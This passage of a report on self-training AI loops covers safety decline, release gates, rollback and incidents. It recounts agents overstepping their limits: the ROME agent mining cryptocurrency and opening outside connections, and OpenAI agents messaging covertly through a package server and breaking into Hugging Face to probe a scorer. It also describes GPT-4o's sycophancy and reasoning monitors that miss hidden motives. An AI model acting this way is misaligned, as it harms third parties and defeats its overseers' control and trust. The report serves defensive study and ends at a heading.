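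The tool experiments have no measurement from before the agent changed. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could create a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where a flaw would matter, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of these runs were unsafe, but an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have done just as badly. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, though this rose to 69.0% when the prompt included an instruction to check for safety.

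Agents that edit their own code can also damage the tools used to check them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding system that Zhang and colleagues later extended, removed logging that its own detector relied on.

### Loss of ability from generated data

In the experiments above, task performance generally improved while safety declined. Older research describes a different problem, model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data makes a model worse at reproducing the original data. Gong and colleagues note that collapse is not necessarily a safety failure and that it depends partly on whether real data remains available.

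A simple example shows why real data helps. Suppose a model has to learn one number, the average of some measurements, from *n* real examples with variance σ². The expected squared error of its estimate is σ²/*n*. If each later round discards the old data and trains only on *n* examples from the previous model, every round adds another σ²/*n*. After *k* rounds, the expected squared error is

*k* · σ²/*n*.

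If the team instead keeps the real data and all the generated data, the new batch makes up only 1/*k* of the total in round *k*. Its contribution to the expected squared error shrinks by a factor of *k*², so the total is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) · σ²/*n*,

which never exceeds about 1.65 · σ²/*n*. After ten rounds, it is 1.55 times the original value, compared with ten times if the team discards old data. Language models are much more complicated, but the example shows why a team should add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it.

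Loops in which a program checks the answers also receive new information from outside the model, so they need not collapse in this way, but they can still stop improving. According to *J-Zero* (2026), two earlier self-training methods peaked in their second round and then declined, while its own method was still improving in the tenth. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) finds that once a model has learned what it can from the loop's own tasks, further training mostly teaches it to copy itself.

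Keeping real data in the training mix may not protect safety. Mathematics problems, for example, may preserve mathematical ability without providing any examples of refusals. A team that wants to preserve refusals should probably include examples of them in the mix and test refusal separately.

### What a causal claim requires

A fall in safety after self-training does not prove that the model's use of its own output was the cause. Gong and colleagues propose starting two systems from the same state, letting one update and freezing the relevant part of the other. The effect after *h* rounds is the average difference

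Γ = E[*g*(updated system after *h* rounds) − *g*(frozen system after *h* rounds)],

where *g* is a safety score from the same outside evaluator. The tasks, the testing effort and everything else that is not under study should also match. The E means an average over repeated runs, because training involves chance.

The Absolute Zero results come close to meeting this standard. The test prompts and judges were fixed, and on three of the four benchmarks the model always picked its most likely next word. A frozen model would therefore give essentially the same answers at any time, so the starting model can be the frozen comparison. This is good evidence that the training made these models less safe. But each model had only one published training run, so the size of the average effect is uncertain.

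The evidence does not show that self-written tasks were responsible. To test that, the researchers would need a third group of models trained for equally long on coding tasks written by people. Shao and colleagues point to earlier studies in which training on harmless, human-selected data weakened safety. Ordinary development can also move safety in both directions. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one branch of the OLMo 3 model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests at the start, 3.0% after its first stage of instruction training and 3.9% at the end. Self-training may therefore be no worse per step than other training that ignores safety, but a self-training loop can run many more steps before anyone checks.

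The other experiments are further from the standard. Wang and colleagues' attack involves a random search, so attacking a frozen copy 20 times would have shown how much the harm score varies by chance. A useful comparison for the workflow would be a fixed system that also picks one of three answers. Results also depend on starting conditions. Shao and colleagues tested the same 72-billion-parameter model in a memory experiment and in the workflow experiment. Before any changes, it refused 46.3% of malicious-code requests in one and 36.3% in the other.

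### Small models, short runs and test prompts

Most of the models that trained their own weights had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are far more capable and have had much more safety training. That training might hold up better under repeated self-training, but a more capable model might find more unsafe ways to score well. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

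The runs were also short. Shao and colleagues tracked 200 steps, Wang and colleagues 20 rounds, and only one of Liu and colleagues' experiments reached 5,000 steps. In Liu and colleagues' work, refusals fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so extending the early trend in a straight line would overstate the decline. The studies also give little basis for predicting the effects of months of deployment, when users, tools and tasks change too.

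Finally, these experiments mainly measure how a model answers openly harmful requests. A customer-support model rarely receives a request for malware, so a 30-point drop in refusals does not mean that 30% more of its conversations will cause harm. Its more likely failures, such as issuing refunds to earn high ratings, might not show up in a refusal test. An organisation that runs a self-training loop therefore needs tests based on the actions its own system can take, as well as the standard benchmarks.

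## Experiments that test release gates and rollback

If self-training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, a release gate has to detect this before the update takes effect. Three studies from 2026 tested gates with deliberately harmful updates or corrupted data. The studies cover agents that edit their own instructions, a simulated robot arm, and small models that classify incoming data. All three compared their gates with simpler rules, so they also measured the drawbacks of caution.

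### Checking whether a gain is real

A greedy gate keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Several recent designs use a significance test instead. *SAGE* (2026) compares two versions of an agent's skill item by item and requires a statistically significant gain. ZayxShawn's sequential test has the same aim. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each proposed edit a shrinking share of a total error budget and corrects for how accepted edits change the conditions of later tests. The paper does not prove that the combined method is safe when the system proposing the edits can exploit weaknesses in the test.

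These gates check only whether an improvement is real, and deleting a safeguard can produce a real improvement. Safety checks take time, so an agent may finish more tasks without them. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured what happened to safeguards in 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules.

### Masking and margin

The researchers used two simulated environments. In one, AppWorld, an agent works with apps such as Gmail and Venmo and keeps notes of login details. As a trap, some tasks include a note with another user's working login, which the agent doesn't need. The starting harness has four written safeguards. They label each note with its owner, allow a noted login only if it matches the requester's own, require a check of the account after login, and forbid acting for anyone else. A program records any misuse.

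In OpsSim, the agent clears old entries from a computer service, and the traps tempt it to delete entries still in use. One of the four safeguards is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting.

Two of the AppWorld safeguards are enough to show the problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, the results on trap tasks were:

| Safeguards in the harness | Runs with misuse | Margin |
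|---|---|---|
| Owner label and login check | 0% | 2 |
| Owner label only | 0% | 1 |
| Login check only | 0.8% | 1 |
| Neither | 69.2% | 0 |

Deleting the owner label from the full pair changes almost nothing, because the login check still prevents the harm. Deleting the login check afterwards is disastrous. The first deletion is what So and colleagues call *masked*. A gate that tests only the harness left by the first deletion shows it to be about as safe as before, although deleting the login check would now make it fail.

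They count a harness as protected if the agent causes harm on at most 5% of trap tasks. The *margin* is the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected. If *T* is the set of safeguards and *h*(*T*) is the harm rate with that set, then

*m*(*T*) = min { |*T* \ *T*′| : *T*′ ⊆ *T*, *h*(*T*′) > 0.05 }.

The full set of four safeguards also has a margin of only 2. Removing the owner label and the login check leaves two safeguards that allow misuse in 5.8% of runs, just over the limit.

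A small safety test will rarely detect a masked deletion. The loops usually compared versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained traps. If the new harness causes new harm on at most 5% of traps, the chance of seeing it in four traps is at most 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%. The measured rate of new harm after such deletions was 1.6%, which makes the chance about 6%.

### When a gate accepts a deletion

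Since the safety test usually finds nothing, task success decides. Let *g* be the average gain in success from deleting a safeguard, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and *n* the number of tasks. The standardised gain is

*z* = *g*√*n* / σ.

Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The chances of acceptance are then roughly

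- greedy gate: Φ(*z*)
- paired significance gate: Φ(*z* − *z*_α)

The paired gate counts only tasks that exactly one version solves, and accepts the candidate if it solves significantly more of them than the other version. At the 5% level, *z*_α is about 1.645.

If a safeguard has no effect on performance, *z* = 0, so the greedy gate accepts its deletion about half the time and the paired gate about 5% of the time. The greedy gate rejects ties, which lowers its acceptance rate. In the experiment, it accepted about 40% of edits that changed nothing.

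The paired gate offers much less protection when a safeguard slows the agent down. If deleting the safeguard raises success by ten percentage points and σ is 0.4, the gate would accept the deletion about 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 and 86% with 120. Larger tests accept the deletion more often because they detect the gain in task success more reliably, but they don't measure the loss of safety.

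### What happened in the loops

In 393 of the 411 loops, each round included a proposal to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. These loops therefore measure how gates respond to proposed deletions, not how often a real system would propose them. Most ran for eight rounds. The table gives results for five of the gates in AppWorld, where the safeguards had little downside, with six loops per gate. The last column shows misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, ran the final harnesses.

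| Gate | Accepts a candidate if | Loops left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | It solves more tasks and causes no new harm on the traps in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large audit | It solves more tasks and passes a safety test of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | It solves more tasks and stays protected after the removal of any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
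| Paired | Its gain in success is significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Four of the greedy loops deleted every safeguard, and the apparent gains were mostly noise. On fresh tasks, the final greedy harnesses solved 35.8%, compared with 40.0% for the original.

The paired gate did much worse in OpsSim when the agent had only three steps per task. The agent solved 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and all of them with none. Under this limit, 7 of 12 paired loops ended unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 greedy loops. The gate was working as designed, because deleting safeguards did raise the agent's success rate.

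To vary the cost precisely, the researchers gave the agent a fourth step, which made the safeguards free, and then had the owner fail to reply on some tasks. This table shows how many of six paired loops lost protection:

| Harmless tasks lost to the safeguard | 20-task tests | 40-task tests | 120-task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8.3% | Not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15.0% | 0 | 6 | Not run |

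The researchers had predicted this pattern before the runs. The 120-task column is less reliable because its tests drew repeatedly from only 60 tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks does not have this problem, and its result is clear.

Small tests are not safer in general. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one safeguard against it, a larger safety test, the 120-run audit, rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted, because each deletion immediately caused measurable harm. A team that enlarges a test should therefore add safety cases as well as ordinary tasks. It still needs another method to protect safeguards that overlap.

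### A harness that passed its safety checks

One AppWorld loop shows the risk of losing a safety margin. Its gate tested every trap in the batch but still accepted three deletions of checks in a row, leaving only the login check. It then rejected all five proposals to delete the login check. With DeepSeek, the final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, within the 5% limit. With Qwen3-30B, it misused them in 57.5% of runs, while the original harness never did. With two stronger models, the rate was at most 5%.

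Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of harmless AppWorld tasks, so few organisations would choose it for this job. But its low ability alone does not explain the misuse. Among the different final harnesses, those that kept the owner label and at least one other safeguard had 2 cases of misuse in 200 runs, compared with 89 in 200 for those without the label. The label was the main safeguard against misuse by Qwen3-30B, but DeepSeek did not need it. A company that tests its harness only with its main model could run into the same problem if it sends some requests to a cheaper one.

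### The price of strictness

The paired gate also blocks useful updates. It passed a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. Relaxing the significance level from 5% to 20% raised the paired gate's pass rate to 54%, but it would have accepted 17% of masked deletions instead of 4%. An improvement of 27.5 points passed 91% of the time even at the 5% level.

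The protection also does not last indefinitely. In So and colleagues' simulations of longer AppWorld runs, about 20% of paired loops were unprotected by round 64 and nearly 80% by round 200. A nightly loop would reach round 200 in less than seven months. A sequential test similar to ZayxShawn's reduced the share unprotected by round 200 to 12%, but it passed the 7.5-point improvement only 2% of the time and helped little when the safeguards were costly.

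### Two ways to keep the margin

The first remedy is to freeze the safety text and let the loop edit everything else. Four of the 18 loops in which a model freely rewrote the harness used this rule. Their final harnesses solved 72.5% of harmless tasks, up from 40% for the original, with no misuse under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered the success rate by about 5 percentage points compared with the greedy gate.

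Freezing works only if the team knows which text matters. One loop left the frozen rules unchanged but elsewhere added advice against extra account checks. A similar problem arose with GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, which was run three times with nothing frozen. GEPA kept the credential rules word for word, but in two runs it turned the notes' template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. Those two harnesses misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs under Qwen3-30B, and in none under DeepSeek. These are too few runs to estimate how common the problem is.

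The second remedy is the margin-aware gate in the table above. It removes each safeguard in turn from the candidate and checks that the rest still prevent the harm. This kept every stress loop protected in both environments. However, the gate needs 30 extra runs per safeguard, and its success rate in three-step OpsSim was 35 percentage points lower than the greedy gate's. It also checks whole safeguards but not their wording, and it let the model weaken the login check in all three loops with free rewriting.

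### How far to trust these results

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 predictions behind the main claims, 7 held. Most of the others were right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size, and none reversed a claim. In one informative failure, they predicted that the veto gate would lose no loops when each trap had a single safeguard, but it lost five of six. The study therefore gives good evidence for masking and much weaker evidence for exact rates elsewhere.

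All of these loops edit the harness, not the model's weights. The same reasoning about which changes a gate accepts should apply to weight updates, because a gate that rewards task success will favour any change that produces it. The remedies are harder to transfer, because nobody can list a model's learned safeguards and delete them one by one, and the weights have no exact equivalent of frozen text. The closest equivalent is Liu and colleagues' penalty for changing the features behind refusals.

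A team can still apply the idea to the system as a whole. If a filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, a test of the complete system could miss that the model itself no longer refuses them. Testing each candidate with the filter switched off would reveal this. A loop that trains weights also puts a new model under the same harness in every round, so the harness needs a new safety test every round, even if nobody has edited it.

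### Checking updates to a robot's skills

A gate can check more than scores. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a full release path for a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The program that plans the robot's actions stays fixed while the robot's skills are updated. Each new version of a skill passes through registration, compatibility checks, a sandbox, a shadow run, activation, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback.

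Four compatibility checks decide how far a candidate may go:

- **Interface:** can the existing planner still call the skill correctly?
- **Policy:** do the current rules cover everything the new version can do?
- **Behaviour:** have retries, delays, rule violations or other anomalies increased?
- **Recovery:** can the system still stop the skill safely and return to the old version?

The recovery check is unusual because it takes place before release. In the paper's example, a new grasping skill uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. It succeeds more often, and each movement stays within the force limit. But the rollback procedure relied on that check, so the new skill's failures are harder to reverse.

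In the screening test, the researchers mixed 18 harmless candidates with 24 deliberately faulty ones. The checks accepted all the harmless candidates and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The six they missed had small faults that put them close to the thresholds. The checks blocked all 24 when the thresholds were 10% stricter, but only nine when they were 10% looser. The researchers had designed most of the faults to violate one of the checks, so the test is weak evidence of how the checks would handle faults that nobody has anticipated.

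The sandbox accounted for 60% of the detections before activation, and the later shadow runs for the other 40%. One fault, unstable repeated attempts under live timing, never showed up in the sandbox. This supports keeping both stages, at least for systems where timing matters.

The researchers then ran six rounds of upgrades and repeated the whole process 15 times. Results in the final round were:

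| Rule | Task success | Unsafe share of activated versions | Episodes with rule violations or near-violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Replace the old version immediately | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Use the full release path | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety difference is large and statistically significant. Immediate replacement gained 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading, while the release path gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the release path keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Success varied widely between runs, so it is uncertain how much of that benefit the release path loses.

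### What counted as a successful rollback

To test rollback, Qin and colleagues activated new versions and then disturbed the robot with sensor noise, shifted objects, slow motors or all three together. They repeated the test five times, with 48 rollback attempts each time, and 79.6% of the attempts succeeded.

A rollback counted as a success only if the robot returned to a safe, working state after reloading the old version. This standard is sensible, and it may explain some of the failures, because the old version had to cope with the same disturbance. The rate covers only rollbacks that the monitor triggered, so faults that the monitor missed did not count as failures.

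The simulation also made recovery easier than it would be in reality. PyBullet, the physics simulator, can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm might be pressing against an object and have to move away safely first. The test did not include later versions that had learned from the bad one.

Checking recovery before release seems to help. Without that check, the estimated success rate falls from 79.6% to 58.3%. The lower figure is less certain because it comes from records of the full system, not a new run of the experiment.

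### Retrain, alert or roll back

Both of those studies start with an existing candidate. Sadeghian and colleagues also tested when a system should produce one. Their system monitors a small classifier as it processes a stream of data, such as electricity prices or flight delays, and can leave the classifier unchanged, retrain it, alert a person or roll it back.

The system retrains its model only when a detector reports drift, at least 70% of the correct answers for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector reports drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the system sends an alert and keeps the old model.

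Every retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary. In the first stage, it receives 20% of the traffic until the system has 300 cases with known answers. In the second, it handles all the traffic for another 600 such cases, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The new model must also show a small but real advantage on cases where only one of the two models is right.

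The canary *fails closed*, which means missing evidence counts against the new model. If the correct answers do not arrive before a deadline, the system returns to the old model and sends an alert. It does the same if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted data.

The system also bans retraining after a rollback. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the ban lasts until the data has been clean for a while or a time limit expires. If the cause was a poor result on clean data, the ban is shorter, and a severe fall in accuracy can override it.

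### How the three-response system compared with simpler rules

The researchers expected this system to beat simpler rules almost everywhere, but it did not. They compared it with six alternatives on 13 data streams, scoring each by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining equalled the loss from one wrong prediction, retraining either on a fixed schedule or at every drift alarm had the best average score on every stream, with one tie.

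The careful system did better when each retrain carried a high penalty, measured in wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every alarm and never retraining over a range of penalties. On one of them, this range ran from about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retrain. Frequent retraining did better below the range, and never retraining did better above it.

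The corrupted-data test was the most disappointing, since rollback should be most useful there. The researchers made the corruption subtle enough to evade the input checks. The system then rolled back for poor performance in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored about 8% lower than simply retraining at every alarm. One reason is that it trained on fewer examples, because it did not wait for all the answers to arrive.

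Removing the canary, which also made rollback impossible, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams at the low retraining cost. The canary had rejected many new models that would have helped. On the forest-cover data, a simpler system with the same canary rolled back up to 57 times per run.

The system's caution did prevent some unnecessary retraining. Across 30 runs on one stream with a sudden artificial change, the system retrained 60 times before the change, while the rule that retrained at every alarm did so 510 times. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, because the original data also contained real drift.

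Handling rollbacks differently depending on their cause also helped in one follow-up test. In all 30 runs, the system that did this had resumed learning by the time a real change arrived, while a version with a single fixed waiting period was still locked. The system's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed-wait version. The researchers built this test's data stream after an earlier test had found no difference, so the result shows that the feature can help but not how often it would.

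This result does not show that canaries are useless, because the score gives every wrong prediction the same weight. Leaking a customer's address would count no more than misjudging a flight delay. The study is much better evidence that a cautious gate can reject useful updates, so a team should record what its canary rejects and later test a sample of those candidates to see whether the caution is worth the useful updates lost.

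### What organisations would need tested

None of these experiments tested a release gate on a language model that trained its own weights. The table lists what an organisation with such a model would need to know, alongside the closest test so far.

| Question | Closest test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gate prevent a loss of safety from weight training? | So and colleagues' harness edits | The same loop with and without the gate, training real weights |
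| Does it still work after hundreds of updates? | Eight rounds of harness edits and six of robot upgrades | A long run; the longer harness results are simulations |
| Does it catch faults that nobody planned? | Planted faults in the robot study; GEPA's unplanned changes | Many faults that arise during training |
| Does rollback repair the damage? | The robot's return to a safe state | Repair of memories, later models and effects on customers |
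| Do human approvals catch what tests miss? | None of the three measured this | Reviewers who judge real candidates, some with hidden faults |

A small team could fill part of this gap by starting two loops from the same checkpoint, putting a gate in only one, and measuring safety after every round with a test that neither loop uses. The decline in Shao and colleagues' experiments appeared within 200 training steps on 7-billion-parameter models, so a first trial would not need a large model.

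To test rollback, the team could add one harmful batch of training data to both loops and let several later versions learn from it. The team would then restore the last good version, remove the affected data and resume training. Safety scores over the following rounds would show whether the fault came back.

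## Incident reports: how controls performed when something went wrong

Incident reports show how controls perform when staff do not know a fault is coming, unlike in an experiment, where researchers choose the fault and know when to look for it. None of the three organisations below was running a closed self-training loop. Alibaba and OpenAI had incidents while training or testing AI agents, OpenAI had another after releasing an update to ChatGPT, and the trading firm Knight Capital had one with ordinary software in 2012. All three had some of the controls that the checklists recommend.

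### ROME: an alert from the cloud firewall

ROME is a model that Alibaba trained to work as an agent, mainly on programming tasks. AI agents built and checked many of those tasks, so its training partly resembled a self-training loop. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), each task runs in its own sandbox, and a small proxy enforces rules on outgoing traffic. It is unclear which rules were in force during the incident. The servers also had a managed firewall from Alibaba Cloud, separate from the training software.

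Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, so staff compared the firewall's alerts with their own records:

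1. They took the time of each violation from the firewall.
2. They looked up what the training system was doing at that time. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.
3. They read the model's logs for those episodes and found that the agent itself had started the actions that produced the traffic.

A match between the time of an alert and the time of a training episode is weak evidence unless staff also know which sandbox sent the traffic. Suppose episodes that run code take up a tenth of a server's time. One alert would fall within such an episode by chance 10% of the time, and five independent alerts would all do so only 0.001% of the time. But on a server that runs dozens of episodes at once, some agent is nearly always running code, so a match in time means little. To trace traffic to a sandbox, a team needs synchronised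 clocks, a sandbox identifier on every network record, and training logs kept long enough to search.

In the most serious case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an address outside Alibaba's cloud and used graphics chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of an assigned task or needed to complete one. The training metrics gave no early warning, probably because they measured success at the assigned tasks, which an agent can achieve while also mining cryptocurrency. A cap on each sandbox's computing time might have caught the mining, but not the outside connection.

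In its account of the incident, the team doesn't say who had the authority to stop training or whether anyone stopped it. Since the violations returned over several runs, training must have continued or restarted before staff knew the cause.

Afterwards, the team searched the logs of its whole dataset for similar behaviour and built new training data from what it found. An automated system inserted temptations into ordinary tasks, such as a chance to finish a code edit faster by changing protected system files. The team then produced examples of an agent completing these tasks safely, for later training. This may make the behaviour rarer, but the account does not include counts of violations before and after, or mention any change to the network rules. In a self-training loop, later updates could weaken what the model learned from the safety examples, but an outside firewall would still work.

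### OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings before the breach

OpenAI had more controls than the ROME team described, but its incident was much more serious. In July 2026 its agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were meant to work separately, in sandboxes with restricted network access. They could install software through a shared package server inside OpenAI. A security tool monitored the research network for suspicious activity. OpenAI also had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not use them on these evaluations. Because the evaluations tested hacking ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that restrict hacking in its public products.

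The trouble began in training, where agents found that they could use the package server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. The main events, as OpenAI reports them, were:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | The security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
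| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the package server crash | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and revoked their credentials |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt server came online | Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, without knowing its source |
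| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Evidence linked the agents to the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

The alert on 27 June gave staff a good opportunity to stop the run. The alert was genuine, and responders had found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network. OpenAI does not explain why staff let the run continue. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal for agents taking a hacking test. When the alert came, the agents had already had administrator access to the server for a day, and they kept it for another week.

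These responders' findings did not reach everyone who needed them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board or its significance, although one team had seen agents using it in late May and the June responders had also found it.

In July, staff therefore dealt with the compromised server but not with the agents' wider behaviour. They closed the known security hole, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the server, but agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. The rebuild erased the agents' messages but did not change the models' weights, and the experimental model had trained during the weeks when agents could send messages and get online. An organisation that restarts a self-training loop after an incident faces the same problem, because cleaning the infrastructure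 does not remove behaviour the model has already learned.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluations. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the experimental model's family, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family still in use.

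### Impossible tasks and the agents' motives

The hacking test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussions, and hard tasks keep agents working longer.

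Self-training loops are also likely to produce impossible tasks, especially if they reward the proposer for tasks at the limit of the solver's ability. The Absolute Zero Reasoner gives its proposer no reward for a task that the solver never solves, but the solver has to attempt the task first. A time limit and a way for the solver to report a broken task without losing reward would reduce the pressure to cheat.

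Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained each answer. Keeping the answers secret would not have removed that motive. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

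Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the experimental model.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new design puts high-risk code behind two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster, so the second should still block agents that get past the first. Supporting services such as the package server must not have a less protected route to the outside either. This addresses the immediate weakness better than repairing one server did, provided the two layers do not share a flaw or an administrator account.

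OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. Staff could then stop every ExploitGym run at once without finding each one. As of 26 August, these tools were unfinished.

OpenAI also has a new rule for alerts. Fortune (2026) reported that monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training run or evaluation unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 19 July had been in that category, the rule would have required staff to pause the evaluations by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule would also have required a pause on 27 June if that alert had been in the same category, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

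Even the hour that the two time limits allow may be too long. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that average rate, agents could take almost 300 actions in an hour. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it alerts do not respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

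The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* put the monitoring's overhead at roughly 20% extra computing power. Giving models the instructions and harness from OpenAI's public products takes less computing power and may also help. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But evaluators measuring a model's full hacking ability may need to leave out some safeguards, so they cannot rely on those safeguards for containment.

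OpenAI is also writing clearer rules for staff on when to escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run. In training, it is expanding its use of scorers that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI studied the incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, then judged them on the same incident. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' developers had never seen. The estimate also doesn't cover whether staff would have acted on the alert.

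Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are also limited because that reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model's actions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. In this incident the agents' reasoning showed their plans unusually openly, which made it useful evidence, but a later model's reasoning might reveal less.

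### GPT-4o: an update that passed its tests

OpenAI's release process failed in April 2025, without any security breach, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

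A later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks in place. Automated tests covered abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model. A small number of users then tried the candidate in an A/B test, which, like a canary release, compares two versions on live traffic.

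The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings also made the process a partial feedback loop, since people's reactions to the model's answers helped to train its successor.

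The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and decided to launch.

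A larger A/B test would probably have made that decision look even safer. People often like agreement, so approval scores can rise as the model becomes more sycophantic. Adding users would have measured their approval more precisely, but not whether the advice was good for them. The test needed a different measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

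The software rollback worked because the old version was intact, staff had a faster partial remedy to use in the meantime, and the change affected only the model. It could not undo decisions that people had made on the model's advice. OpenAI did not say in its account what happened to the ratings that users gave the faulty version. If they went into later training, the behaviour could have returned.

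OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users and said it would announce even small updates. Letting a tester's doubts block a launch is the most important of these changes, because a sycophancy test will not catch the next unexpected fault. But this rule will be hard to apply consistently, because testers will also have doubts about harmless updates.

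### Knight Capital: a rollback that increased the losses

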